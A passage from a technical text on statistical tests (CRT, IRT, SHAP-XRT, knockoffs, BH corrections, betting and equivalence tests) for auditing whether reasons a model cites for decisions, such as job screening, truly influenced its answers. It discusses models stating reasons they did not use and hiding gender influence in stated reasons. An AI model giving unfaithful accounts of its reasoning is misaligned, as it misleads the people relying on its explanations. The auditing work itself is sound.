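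Burns and colleagues instead intend Q to supply uninformative replacement values. In one of their simulations, each feature came from a normal distribution centred on 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise from one centred on 0. They set Q to the distribution centred on 0, so a feature could count as important only if its value came from the one centred on 4. For photographs, Q was software that fills a region with plausible background. They also want the replacements to be realistic, because a model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. It is less obvious what value would be uninformative for a degree or an employment gap, so an auditor reporting an IRT result should say which replacement values they used.

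The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT), also from Burns and colleagues, needs only one redraw for each attribute. The auditor computes z = T(f(x)) − T(f(x̃)) for every attribute and selects those with a large z, using the knockoff+ threshold from the previous section. If an attribute's real and redrawn statistics have the same distribution, its z is equally likely to be positive or negative, as the threshold requires. To detect influence in either direction, the auditor draws one more replacement and sets T to the squared distance from the model's output on that replacement.

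The false discovery rate stays below the target α if the values of z are independent. At a target of 10%, the threshold rule selects either at least ten attributes or none, so the OSFT can never select anything from a single application with five attributes. The auditor has to pool many applications, and with N attributes in each, the guarantee loosens from α to Nα. To guarantee 10% with five attributes per application, the auditor would have to set α at 2%, and the rule would then select either at least 50 attribute values across all the applications or none.

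### Shapley values and p-values

Many explanation tools rate attributes by their Shapley values, an idea from game theory. When the observed values of a set C of the other attributes are already known, learning an attribute's observed value can change the expected score. The attribute's Shapley value φ is a weighted average of these changes over all possible sets C. It has no built-in cut-off for deciding which attributes matter.

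Teneggi and colleagues attach a hypothesis test to each term of this average. Let X̃_C be an application that keeps the applicant's observed values for the attributes in C and redraws all the others from their true distribution given those values. The null hypothesis of SHAP-XRT, for attribute j and set C, is

f(X̃_C∪{j}) and f(X̃_C) have the same distribution.

For example, j could be eight years of experience and C could contain only the degree. The auditor draws and scores one application that keeps both values, then K applications that keep only the degree. The IRT's formula then gives the p-value, with the first score in place of t. The auditor may also replace each score with a summary of L scores, such as their mean.

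With single scores between 0 and 1, the expected p-value has a simple link to the attribute's contribution

γ = E[f(X̃_C∪{j}) − f(X̃_C)].

The difference inside the brackets is never more than 1, so its mean γ cannot exceed the probability that the difference is positive. The probability that f(X̃_C) is at least as large as f(X̃_C∪{j}) is therefore at most 1 − γ. Putting this into the formula for the p-value gives

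expected p ≤ 1 − γK/(K + 1).

If γ is negative, Teneggi and colleagues also prove that

expected p ≥ (1 + Kγ²)/(K + 1).

With a large K and a cut-off of 0.05, these bounds guarantee that the expected p-value is below the cut-off if γ is more than 0.95, and above it if γ is less than about −0.22. For contributions in between, the bounds don't determine whether the expected p-value is above or below the cut-off. Even a contribution of 0.6 guarantees only that the expected p-value is at most 0.4.

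The Shapley value corresponds to the combined null hypothesis that the attribute has no effect given any set C. Twice the weighted average of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for this hypothesis, and its expectation is at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)). This bound falls to 0.05 only when the Shapley value φ is about 0.975, close to its maximum.

When C contains all the other attributes and each comparison uses single scores, SHAP-XRT is the same procedure as the IRT with the true distribution as Q. The interpretation differs because SHAP-XRT treats the application as fixed. The real score is then one number, and the null hypothesis holds only if redrawing the attribute never changes it. The determinism objection therefore applies again to a neural network's score. Yet the test often fails to reject, even when the attribute plainly mattered.

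### Why a decisive but common value gets a large p-value

Suppose the model accepts every applicant without an employment gap and rejects everyone else. It accepts one applicant and cites the lack of a gap. The cited reason is faithful because it decided the answer. But suppose 95% of applicants who share this applicant's other attributes also have no gap.

To run the local test, the auditor redraws the gap from its true distribution. About 95% of the redraws put back the value that was already there, and the model says yes again. Each of these ties counts towards the p-value. With 199 redraws, the p-value will on average be

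(1 + 0.95 × 199)/200 ≈ 0.95.

The SHAP-XRT bound gives the same figure. The score is 1 with the real value and averages 0.95 after a redraw, so the contribution is 0.05 and the upper bound on the expected p-value is about 0.95. Extra redraws only bring the p-value closer to 0.95. In general, when an answer depends entirely on whether an applicant has a certain value, the p-value is roughly the share of similar applicants who have that value.

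A rejected applicant with a gap would get a p-value of about 0.05 in a test for lower scores, because only 5% of redraws produce another gap. So the test seems to give strong evidence that a gap led to one applicant's rejection, but no evidence that the lack of a gap led to another's acceptance, even though the model applied the same rule to both. Explanations for ordinary applicants will often cite common values, and a local test like this would fail to support those explanations.

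Averaging gets around the limit but brings back the determinism problem. If each redrawn statistic is the mean of 100 scores, the chance that all 100 equal the common value is only 0.6%. Nearly every mean therefore falls below the real score of 1, and the expected p-value with 199 such means is about 0.01. But as Teneggi and colleagues note, with enough scores in each mean, any positive contribution gives the smallest possible p-value. Even a contribution of 0.0001 would be enough.

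### Forcing the value to differ

The auditor could instead change "no gap" to "a gap of one year" and run the model again. In the example, the answer changes from yes to no, so one rerun is enough to show that the lack of a gap was decisive.

Redrawing and forcing measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, makes the same distinction for Shapley values, separating the effect of forcing a feature to a baseline value from the change in the expected prediction on learning the feature's observed value. The two can differ widely when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses only the degree, and graduates mostly live in the north. Learning that someone lives there raises the model's expected score, but forcing the postcode to change doesn't change the score.

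Researchers disagree about which to use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) favours forcing, because an explanation should concern what happens to the output when someone sets the input. Others object that forcing can create inputs that never occur in real data, where the model's behaviour may mean little. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction need an explanation that is true to the model, which forcing provides. Scientists who use a model to learn about the world may be better served by an explanation that is true to the data. An audit of cited reasons is about the model, so by this criterion it should force the value to differ where it can do so realistically.

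If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor needs no p-value to tell whether a forced change to the input changes the answer. If the model samples its answers, the auditor has to compare two distributions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the original and changed prompts have the same output distribution. In this test, the auditor samples k outputs from each prompt and pools them. Under the null hypothesis the 2k outputs are exchangeable, so the auditor repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of k and counts how often these groups differ at least as much as the original two. If the screening model answers yes in 18 of 20 runs without the gap and in 9 of 20 with it, a test of this kind on the number of yeses gives a p-value of about 0.006.

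For longer texts, Rauba and colleagues compare outputs by similarity of meaning, as measured by another model. A rejection then means that the test detected a shift in meaning. A large p-value means that the test detected no shift on this measure, but the distributions may still differ in other ways.

### Concepts in place of input fields

Some cited reasons do not correspond to a field that anyone can redraw or change. A model may cite a résumé's professional tone, for instance, which runs through the whole text. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define null hypotheses for such concepts. They work with image classifiers that first turn an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and then compute the output from it. Each concept, such as "tail" or "stick", has a vector of its own. Multiplying that vector with the embedding gives Z_j, the amount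 of concept j in the image. Writing Ŷ for the output, the three null hypotheses are:

- Global: Ŷ is independent of Z_j across a population of images.
- Global conditional: Ŷ is independent of Z_j given the amounts of all the other listed concepts.
- Local conditional: for one image and a chosen set S of other concepts, the output has the same distribution whether the auditor draws embeddings that match the image's amounts of the concepts in S, or embeddings that also match its amount of concept j.

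In Teneggi and Sulam's example, the output for "dog" may depend on "stick" across all images but be independent of it once "tail" and "paws" are known. The null hypothesis of marginal independence is then false, and the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true.

The determinism objection does not apply here, even though the output and the concept amounts are all deterministic functions of the same embedding. About 20 concept amounts cannot determine the hundreds of numbers in an embedding. Many embeddings share the same 20 amounts, and the output can vary among them, so conditional independence can hold. However, an auditor cannot tell whether it holds from the classifier's weights. Teneggi and Sulam show that a linear classifier's output can depend on a concept even when its weights are at right angles to the concept's vector, because the parts of the embedding may be correlated.

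An incomplete concept list also means that a rejection can't by itself establish that the classifier uses the tested concept. If sticks mostly appear in pictures with leashes, and "leash" is not on the list, the output may depend statistically on "stick" given the other listed concepts, even though the classifier responds only to leashes. An auditor who codes free-text résumés into five attributes faces the same risk.

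### Randomising the prompts

An auditor who writes the prompts can avoid this risk by filling in the five attributes at random, independently of each other, and running the model once on each form. A CRT on these forms also satisfies the model-X assumption exactly, because the auditor chose the attributes' distribution. Candès and colleagues list this among the situations that suit their method, and their examples include experiments on numerical models, such as climate models.

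In real applications, the auditor would have to estimate the distribution. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* treats the known distribution as part of the null hypothesis and notes that estimating it removes the exact limit on false alarms.

Randomisation also justifies inferring influence from dependence. Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, prove this for conjoint experiments, in which people choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. Their causal null hypothesis is that changing the attribute being tested would not change the distribution of all responses, whatever the other attributes are. Under random assignment, this is equivalent to conditional independence, so the CRT tests it directly. The test remains valid even if one response affects the next.

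Some experimenters rule out implausible profiles, and the CRT can allow for this. In one study that Ham and colleagues reanalysed, a profile could list "doctor" as the profession only if the immigrant had at least two years of college. The test must redraw professions under the same rule, or the fake profiles would differ from the real ones for reasons unrelated to the responses.

Researchers usually analyse conjoint experiments by estimating each attribute's average effect. An attribute that helps in some profiles and hurts in others can have an average effect of zero. In a study of 1,583 American voters, the average effect of a candidate's gender in congressional elections was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the original researchers concluded that voters discriminated by gender only in presidential elections. Ham and colleagues ran a CRT with a statistic that includes combinations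 of attributes, and found that gender mattered in congressional elections too.

Language models show similar cancellation. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven mostly small models choose among five invented doctors with independently randomised attributes, in 3,024 sets. Affiliation with a university hospital raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by only 0.3 percentage points on average, which was not significant. But for a patient with a chronic condition, the affiliation helped the doctor as much as a $19 cut in the fee, and for an uninsured patient it hurt the doctor as much as a fee increase of about $6. Both intervals excluded zero. If a model cited affiliation to the chronic patient, an auditor who looked only at the average might conclude that it had no influence. Gillani and Baig used conventional tests of average effects, but a CRT that holds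 the type of patient fixed along with the other attributes could test whether affiliation matters at all.

Their study also suggests a practical way to answer the determinism objection, which is to decide in advance what size of influence is too small to matter. For gender and ethnicity, they set the limit at 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Female names raised a doctor's chance of being chosen by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2), so the whole interval was above the limit. The models mentioned gender in at most 0.03% of their stated reasons.

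Randomised prompts also remove the problem of common values, since the auditor can put an employment gap on half of the forms even if only 5% of real applicants have one. The results then describe the model's behaviour on those forms. The audit could miss an influence that appears only with a combination of values that is common among real applicants but rare on the forms.

### What a rejection permits an auditor to say

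Each null hypothesis supports a different statement about a cited reason. In the examples, the model accepted an applicant and cited the lack of an employment gap, except in the last three rows, where it cited the résumé's professional tone.

| Test | Statement that a rejection supports |
|---|---|
| CRT on randomised prompts | Gaps influence the model's answers to at least some applications of this kind. |
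| Comparison with paraphrases | Changing the gap alters the model's answers more than harmless rewording does. |
| IRT | This applicant's score is high compared with the scores the model gives after replacing the gap with values from Q. |
| OSFT | The lack of a gap belongs to a list of important values, of which a limited share is expected to be false. |
| SHAP-XRT | Given the attributes in C, the applicant's lack of a gap tends to raise the score. |
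| Forced change | For this applicant, adding that particular gap changes the distribution of the model's answers. |
| Global concept test | Answers vary with tone across résumés, possibly because of something else that goes with tone. |
| Global conditional concept test | Tone carries information about the answers that the other listed concepts lack. |
| Local conditional concept test | Given the chosen concepts, this résumé's tone changes the distribution of the output. |

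An explanation like "Yes, because the applicant has no employment gap" concerns one person, so a forced change is the closest match for it. If the model claims that it never considers gender, an auditor needs the test on randomised prompts, because the answer for one applicant can stay the same even if the model is biased against others.

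## Error control and the number of model calls

An auditor usually has more than one cited reason to check. If a model assesses 50 job applications and cites four reasons for each answer, the auditor has 200 hypotheses to test. Testing so many hypotheses requires stricter cut-offs, and some tests need far more model runs when the cut-off is stricter.

### Corrections for many p-values

An auditor who has p-values for m reasons and wants a false discovery rate of at most q can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH). The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/m, and declares the first r reasons influential. The table shows the limits qr/m for five attributes at q = 0.05, next to the limits of the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY).

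| Rank | Attribute | p-value | BH limit | BY limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Degree | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 2 | Experience | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 3 | Employment gap | 0.028 | 0.03 | 0.013 |
| 4 | Postcode | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| 5 | Gender | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.022 |

The employment gap is the last attribute within its BH limit, so BH selects it and every attribute with a smaller p-value. That includes experience, even though its p-value of 0.022 is over the limit for second place. A Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding, compares every p-value with q/m, here 0.01, and selects only the degree.

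BH keeps the false discovery rate below q if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (Fischer, Barry and Ramdas, 2024) gives the exact condition. Roughly, a larger p-value for an attribute without influence must never make large p-values for the other attributes less likely. BY needs no such condition, because it divides every BH limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of p-values. With five attributes the divisor is 2.28, and BY selects only the degree. With 200 reasons the divisor is 5.88, so BY at 5% is as strict as BH at 0.85%.

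### What dependence between reasons does

If an auditor fills in the fields of randomised prompts independently, the p-values should be close to independent, but they can still be dependent if the tests share a comparison group. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (Luo, Fithian and Lei, 2022) describes trials in which several drugs share one control group. If the control patients happen to do badly, every drug looks effective. Similarly, an auditor might compare four altered prompts with a single batch of outputs from the original prompt. If that batch contains unusually many yeses, all four alterations seem to lower the yes rate.

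Luo and colleagues note that BH has no proven guarantee for the usual two-sided tests in the drug example. An auditor in this position can use BY or generate a separate batch of original outputs for each comparison. Positive dependence also makes false findings cluster in the same audits, so a false discovery rate of 5% can mean that most audits contain no false findings and a few contain many.

Knockoffs remain valid when attributes are dependent, but they lose power because the dependence makes the fakes resemble the originals. *Whiteout* (Li and Fithian, 2021) proves upper limits on the expected number of findings from any version of the original knockoff method for linear regression in such cases. According to Luo and colleagues, even a Bonferroni correction is much more powerful than the best possible version of that method when many drugs share a control group.

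### Why knockoff+ needs at least 1/q findings

At q = 0.1, the knockoff+ rule selects at least ten attributes or none. The minimum is 1/q because of the 1 in the rule's numerator, and each strongly negative statistic raises it by another 1/q. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) gives an equivalent rule, which requires at least (k + 1)/(1 + q) of the k statistics furthest from zero to be positive. For k = 10 and q = 0.1, all ten must be positive.

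With four cited reasons from one answer, q would have to be at least 0.25, so the rule is better suited to a pooled audit of many answers. Even then, the number of influential reasons has to be well above the minimum number of findings. Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 drugs, ten of which worked. At q = 0.2, where the minimum is five findings, knockoffs had much more power than BH. At q = 0.05, the minimum is 20 findings, twice the number of working drugs, and knockoffs found almost nothing.

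Their "calibrated" knockoffs remove this minimum. The auditor keeps everything that knockoff+ selects, then runs a fallback test on promising attributes that it missed. The fallback test's threshold is set to use whatever part of the permitted false discovery rate knockoff+ left unused. This often adds attributes to the list but takes a few times as much computing. When one answer cites four reasons, though, computing four p-values and correcting them for multiple testing is simpler.

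### How many redraws a correction requires

With K redraws, the smallest p-value that a CRT or an IRT can produce is 1/(K + 1). For BH to select r reasons together, each of their p-values must be at most qr/m. Combining the two gives

K ≥ m/(qr) − 1.

For 200 reasons at a false discovery rate of 5%, the requirement depends heavily on how many reasons turn out to be influential.

| Reasons selected together | p-value each one needs | Smallest K | Redraws for all 200 reasons |
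|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | 3,999 | 799,800 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 399 | 79,800 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 99 | 19,800 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 39 | 7,800 |

The auditor does not know in advance which row applies. As Fischer and colleagues point out, K has to be large enough for the worst case, in which only one reason has a small p-value and BH is as strict as Bonferroni. The total number of redraws is then about m²/q, so doubling the number of reasons quadruples the total. Under BY, the worst case for 200 reasons requires about 23,500 redraws per reason.

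These figures are also minimums. With K = 3,999, a single redraw that equals or exceeds the real statistic raises the p-value from 0.00025 to 0.0005, which is enough to remove a lone influential reason from the list. An auditor who wants reasonable power should plan for several times as many redraws.

### Counting calls to the model

The number of model calls depends on the test. In a local test like the IRT, every redraw needs a new output, so testing N reasons with K redraws each takes N × K calls, plus one for the original. In a population test like the CRT, redraws need no calls, so the auditor can increase K from 39 to 3,999 without running the model again. The auditor can also use the same 400 answers to test every attribute.

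Forced changes require an intermediate number of model calls. The test by Rauba and colleagues needs k outputs from each of the two prompts, however often the auditor reshuffles the outputs. They chose reshuffling because new calls to the model are usually the main expense.

| Test | Calls to the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IRT | 1 per application and K per reason | 799,850 with K = 3,999 |
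| OSFT, either direction | 1 per application and 2 per reason | 450 |
| Forced change | k per application and k per reason | 5,000 with k = 20 |
| CRT | 1 per prompt | 400 with 400 prompts |

The first three examples are for 50 applications with four cited reasons each. Although the CRT needs few model calls, it does not replace a local test of one applicant's reasons.

When redraws cost no calls, correcting for many tests is fairly cheap, although it still lowers power. Rauba and colleagues give a formula for the number of outputs that restores it after a Bonferroni correction:

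k ∝ (z₁₋α/₂ₘ + z₁₋β)²/ω²,

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, β is the accepted chance of missing an effect and ω is the size of the effect. For 80% power at a 5% cut-off, going from one hypothesis to 200 multiplies k by about 2.6. The worst-case K for a local test grows by a factor of about 200.

### Stopping the redraws early

An auditor running a local test can avoid most of the redraws by watching the results as they come in. Fischer and colleagues developed p-values that stay valid whenever the auditor stops. In the simplest version, the auditor chooses a number h, say 10, and counts a loss each time a redrawn statistic is at least as large as the real one. After t redraws with L losses, the p-value is

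p = h/(t + h − L).

This is the p-value the auditor would get if every later redraw were a loss until the reason had h losses. Treating the skipped redraws as losses can make the p-value too large but never too small. The auditor stops testing a reason when BH selects it or when it reaches h losses.

Fischer and colleagues give an example with 1,000 hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of 10%. An ordinary test needs about 10,000 redraws per hypothesis, or ten million in total, to be able to detect a single effect. But if 100 of the hypotheses have no losses, their p-values fall to 0.01 after 990 redraws. This is the BH limit for 100 findings, so the auditor can stop and report them. Every other hypothesis has also been decided by redraw 999. Many finish much sooner. If half of the redraws for a reason are losses, its test ends after about 20.

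Fischer and colleagues prove that stopping as soon as BH selects a reason does not raise the false discovery rate. They prove the same for stopping early on reasons that look unimportant if the p-values are independent or, with the simple method above, positively dependent.

### Testing by betting

A population test uses its model calls on new prompts, so the way to save calls is to stop collecting answers once the evidence is strong enough. An auditor can't do this with ordinary p-values. If they recompute the p-value after every answer and stop the first time it falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

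Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022), in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*, solved this by turning the CRT into a game. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. To test gender, the game could go like this:

1. Train a predictor of the language model's answers on the forms collected so far.
2. Run the language model on a new form, and draw a fake gender for that form given its other attributes.
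3. Measure the predictor's error on the new answer with the real gender and with the fake one. The payoff W is 1 if the fake gives the larger error, −1 if it gives the smaller error, and 0 if they are equal.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + vW, where v is the share of the wealth at stake.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/α, stop and declare gender influential. For α = 0.05 this means a wealth of 20. Otherwise, add the form to the training data and return to step 1.

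If gender has no influence, the real and fake values are exchangeable, so the payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the expected wealth stays at 1 however good the predictor is. Whenever the auditor stops, the wealth is an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expectation under the null hypothesis is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every form, for as long as the budget lasts.

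The size of the bet affects power but not validity. Suppose the real gender beats the fake one on 60% of the forms where they differ. The best fixed stake is then 20% of the wealth, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 such forms. Since a fake gender matches the real one about half the time, the auditor would need about 300 forms in all. Staking 50% makes the wealth shrink in the long run even though gender matters, and staking everything leaves nothing after the first loss. Shaer and colleagues avoid choosing a stake by averaging the wealth over all stakes from 0 to 1.

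The test needs fewer forms when the influence is stronger. If the real gender won 70% of the time, wealth would reach 20 after about 36 informative forms with the best stake, instead of 150. In a dataset of 1,555 HIV samples, Shaer and colleagues' test linked one mutation to drug resistance after 240 samples. If each sample had been an answer from a language model, the auditor would have avoided about 85% of the calls. For another mutation with a known major effect, wealth reached only 6.5 of the required 20 by the end of the data.

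In Shaer and colleagues' simulations, the betting test, which allows early stopping, had less power than the ordinary CRT with small samples but matched it once the sample size reached about 1,000. Averaging each payoff over several fake values raised the betting test's power by up to 20 percentage points. In an audit, the extra fake values require no calls to the model.

### Which bet to place

In theory, wealth grows fastest if the auditor bets according to the exact probability of each answer given all the attributes, but the auditor has to estimate that probability. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* compares an approximation of this ideal bet with a simpler one that, like Shaer and colleagues' test, uses only the difference between the predictor's errors on real and fake values. The simpler bet ignores some information but requires less estimation,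 and either can perform better. On three mutations from the HIV data, the approximation missed a small effect that most of the simpler bets detected, and it was the slowest to detect a large one. Neither kind of bet raised a false alarm on the mutation with no known effect.

He and Sutherland (2026) report in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* that existing sequential tests are fragile when the auditor has to estimate the distribution of the fakes, and they propose a more robust test. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* gives a more reassuring result for bets on a predictor's errors. It bounds the extra false alarms by the error in the estimated distribution multiplied by how much the predictor still relies on an attribute that carries no information. If either factor is small, there are few extra false alarms.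 On prompts that the auditor randomised, the error in the estimated distribution is zero.

### Lists of reasons from e-values

Teneggi and Sulam test image concepts by betting and rank them by how quickly each test rejects. They use speed because a strong influence takes fewer rounds to detect, and because p-values do not measure effect size. They found this ranking useful in experiments but leave guarantees about it to future work. Betting also requires fewer redraws, since a test of one concept can use one fake value per observation, while an ordinary CRT redraws the whole dataset about a hundred times.

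The method limits the false discovery rate using an earlier result by Wang and Ramdas. A list of r reasons out of m has a false discovery rate of at most q if every reason on it has an e-value of at least m/(qr). This holds for any dependence between the reasons, so the method needs no further penalty like the one in the Benjamini-Yekutieli (BY) procedure.

For 200 reasons at 5%, the required wealth is 4,000 for a single finding and 40 for each of 100 joint findings. These numbers match K + 1 in the table of redraws, but wealth multiplies from round to round instead of adding up as redraws do. At a steady rate of growth, reaching 4,000 therefore takes about 2.8 times as many rounds as reaching 20. Teneggi and Sulam's procedure is somewhat stricter than the general result because it adds concepts to the list one at a time, and the first must reach m/q by itself.

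### Showing that a reason had no influence

These guarantees all limit false claims that a reason was influential, but they don't limit how many influential reasons the auditor misses. For example, an auditor who never reports anything has a false discovery rate of zero. This matters because the accusation people most want to test is usually that a model cited a reason it did not use.

Suppose 160 of the 200 cited reasons influenced the answers, and the test has 50% power after correction. It would detect about 80 of the influential reasons, leaving about 120 of the 200 undetected. An auditor who called those 120 citations unfaithful would be wrong about 80 of them, or two thirds. A stricter correction would reduce false claims of influence, but it would also miss more influential reasons, so the auditor would wrongly call more citations unfaithful.

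Correcting for multiple tests can severely reduce power. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, simulated tests of whether individual reasoning steps changed the probability of an answer by more than 10 percentage points, using 50 outputs before and after each step. Without correction, the test detected a 30-point change about 81% of the time, but it also flagged at least one step in 14% to 25% of simulated traces where nothing changed. The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction reduced that false-alarm rate to 0.2% or less, but it also reduced the chance of detecting the 30-point change to at most 33%.

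Even without a correction, an auditor needs many outputs to detect a small influence. If the model answers yes about half the time, 50 outputs from each of two prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 28 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 10 points with the same probability takes 392 outputs from each. The auditor needs fewer outputs if the model nearly always gives the same answer.

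To claim that a reason had little or no influence, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses a margin below which a shift is too small to matter, like Gillani and Baig's 1.5 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, the null hypothesis is that changing the reason shifts the yes rate by 10 points or more. The auditor runs two one-sided tests, one against a rise that large and one against a fall that large, and both must be significant. At a cut-off of 5%, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −10 and 10 points.

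With 50 outputs from each prompt and a yes rate near one half, that interval extends about 16 points on either side of the estimate, so the equivalence test would fail even if the two observed rates were identical. With a 10-point margin, the test needs about 430 outputs from each prompt to have an 80% chance of success if the true shift is zero. Halving the margin quadruples the number of outputs needed, so a 5-point margin takes about 1,700 and a 1-point margin about 43,000. No number of outputs can establish that the influence is exactly zero.

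*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether giving facts to language models that act as judges narrows the gap between versions of a model more than placebo text does. The result was negative, with a confidence interval for the difference that included zero. An equivalence test ruled out effects of 0.174 standard deviations or more, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.144 standard deviations. After a Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) correction across eleven tests, one positive finding was no longer significant. Every negative finding stayed negative because the correction can only make it harder to reject a null hypothesis.

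An auditor can run both kinds of test on each cited reason and sort the reasons into influential, negligible and undecided. Applying BH or BY to the p-values from the equivalence tests as well limits the share of "negligible" findings that are false. In a small audit, most reasons may be undecided. An equivalence test on an average effect can't rule out influences that cancel across different kinds of applicant, so the margin should apply to each applicant or group that the claim covers.

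### When the model's output chooses the hypotheses

Standard corrections assume the auditor fixed the hypotheses before seeing the data. In an audit of cited reasons, the auditor draws the hypotheses from the model's output and may then use the same output as evidence to test them.

Suppose a model approves half of a set of similar applicants at random, whether or not they have a degree. It cites the degree when it approves an applicant and the employment gap when it rejects one. An auditor collects the answers that cite the degree, removes the degree from those applications and runs the model again. All of the original answers were approvals, but only half of the new ones are. The auditor's selection caused this drop, because the model cites the degree only when it approves, but the drop could be mistaken for a large effect of the degree.

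Fresh runs remove this bias. The auditor uses the first run only to record the cited reasons, then generates new outputs from both the original and the altered applications. Half of each set will be yes, and the apparent effect disappears. If the real statistic in the IRT is a sampled answer, it should also come from a fresh run. An auditor who can read the model's exact probability of a yes directly from the prompt avoids this problem, because that probability is the same on every run.

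Selection also exaggerates effects. Reasons can seem important partly by chance, so the data used to select them overstate their influence, which Burns and colleagues describe as the winner's curse. Du and colleagues measured this by randomly splitting the 50 outputs for each reasoning step into two halves, then selecting steps with an uncorrected test on one half and checking them on the other. Only 10% to 36% of the selected steps passed again, and the measured effects shrank to between 15% and 59% of their original size. With a method that pooled outputs from neighbouring steps, 97% to 99% passed.

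The auditor should also decide which reasons to audit before correcting for multiple tests. Luo and colleagues note that filtering a list of findings can raise its false discovery rate. This can happen if the auditor tests every attribute, applies BH, and then reports only the findings that the model cited. If a list of 40 findings contains two false ones and the model cited four of the 40, including both false ones, half of the reported findings are wrong. To make a claim about cited reasons, the auditor should correct across all the cited reasons and only those, using outputs from fresh runs.

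Fresh runs change the question slightly to how the model tends to answer a prompt, since a new run may produce a different answer with different reasons. An auditor can conclude that the degree affects how often the model accepts this applicant, which is a weaker claim than saying the degree caused the one acceptance in which the model cited it.

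## Why text inputs strain the tests' assumptions

A real résumé is a string of characters with no fixed fields, unlike the job-screening form. To test a reason cited from a résumé, an auditor has to decide which part of the text is the reason. They also have to estimate how the reason varies given the rest of the text, because nobody knows the distribution of résumés.

### Choosing what to test

A CRT compares the same feature across many inputs, so the feature has to exist in all of them. Word positions don't work as features, because the 40th word of one résumé doesn't correspond to the 40th word of another. An auditor could instead test a particular kind of word, a sentence or a concept.

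A single word is easy to redraw, but it can often be predicted from the surrounding text. In "She managed her own ward", a redraw of "she" given "her" will nearly always be "she" again, so the test has little power. A whole sentence is less predictable from the rest of a résumé, but it has far more possible replacements, so its distribution is harder to estimate.

Concepts, such as length of experience, are closest to what models cite. But a person or another model has to extract each concept from the text, and mistakes can cause false findings. For example, if some applicants' degrees are missed, controlling for the recorded degrees doesn't remove all of the influence that degrees have. A postcode that correlates with having a degree can then wrongly appear to influence the model's answer.

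The choice of unit also changes what a result means. In Keita and colleagues' résumés, for example, the measured effect of gender was larger when it included the effect of adjectives such as "decisive".

A concept is also a function of the text, so fixing the whole text fixes the concept. If Z is the complete résumé, the length of experience has only one possible value given Z. Every redraw returns that value, so every fake column is identical to the real one and the CRT's p-value is 1. The null hypothesis is true for every concept, including one that decides the answer by itself.

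The auditor therefore has to hold fixed less than the whole text. One option is to hold fixed a list of other concepts, as Teneggi and Sulam do for images, but the list may be incomplete. Another is to hold fixed the text that remains after the tested passages are removed. To test gender this way, the auditor has to decide whether to remove a phrase like "maternity leave". If the phrase stays, it nearly determines the applicant's gender, so gender will seem to have no influence. If the auditor removes it, the remaining text no longer explains a gap in employment.

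### Facts stated more than once

Suppose a résumé's opening summary gives the applicant's experience as "eight years," and the job dates listed below also add up to eight years. Given either one, the other is nearly certain.

If the two mentions agree in 99% of 400 résumés, redrawing one of them given the other changes only about eight of the 400 values. The real and fake columns are then almost identical, so the test has almost no power. The same is true when the auditor tests the other mention, so both can appear to have no effect on the model's answer.

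Ideally, a test would find the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) point out that this set may not be unique when two features are identical, since either could belong to it. They therefore keep Candès and colleagues' definition of a null feature, under which both copies are null.

An auditor can avoid this problem by testing all the mentions as a group. The CRT's proof does not require the tested feature to be a single column, so the auditor can redraw all the mentions together given the rest of the résumé. A rejection then means that the model's answers depend on the stated experience, but it does not identify which mention the model relied on. The auditor also has to find every mention, because if the group leaves out a phrase like "nursing since 2018", the remaining text still reveals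 the applicant's experience.

### Deletions and implausible replacements

Local tests and forced changes both require the model to read altered text. The easiest alteration is to delete the cited words, but a deletion can change a fact instead of removing it. Deleting "no" from "no criminal record" reverses the meaning, and deleting "eight" from "eight years of experience" leaves a vaguer claim of long experience. Other deletions leave broken sentences of a kind that is rare in the model's training data. If the answer then changes, the auditor can't tell whether the missing fact or the broken sentence caused it. Replacing the words with random ones creates the same ambiguity.

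Deletion also makes the p-value of a local test nearly meaningless. The IRT ranks the real score among K redrawn ones, but there is only one way to delete a phrase. If the model is deterministic, all K redrawn scores are the same, so the p-value is either 1 or 1/(K + 1), and the auditor could make the latter as small as they like by increasing K.

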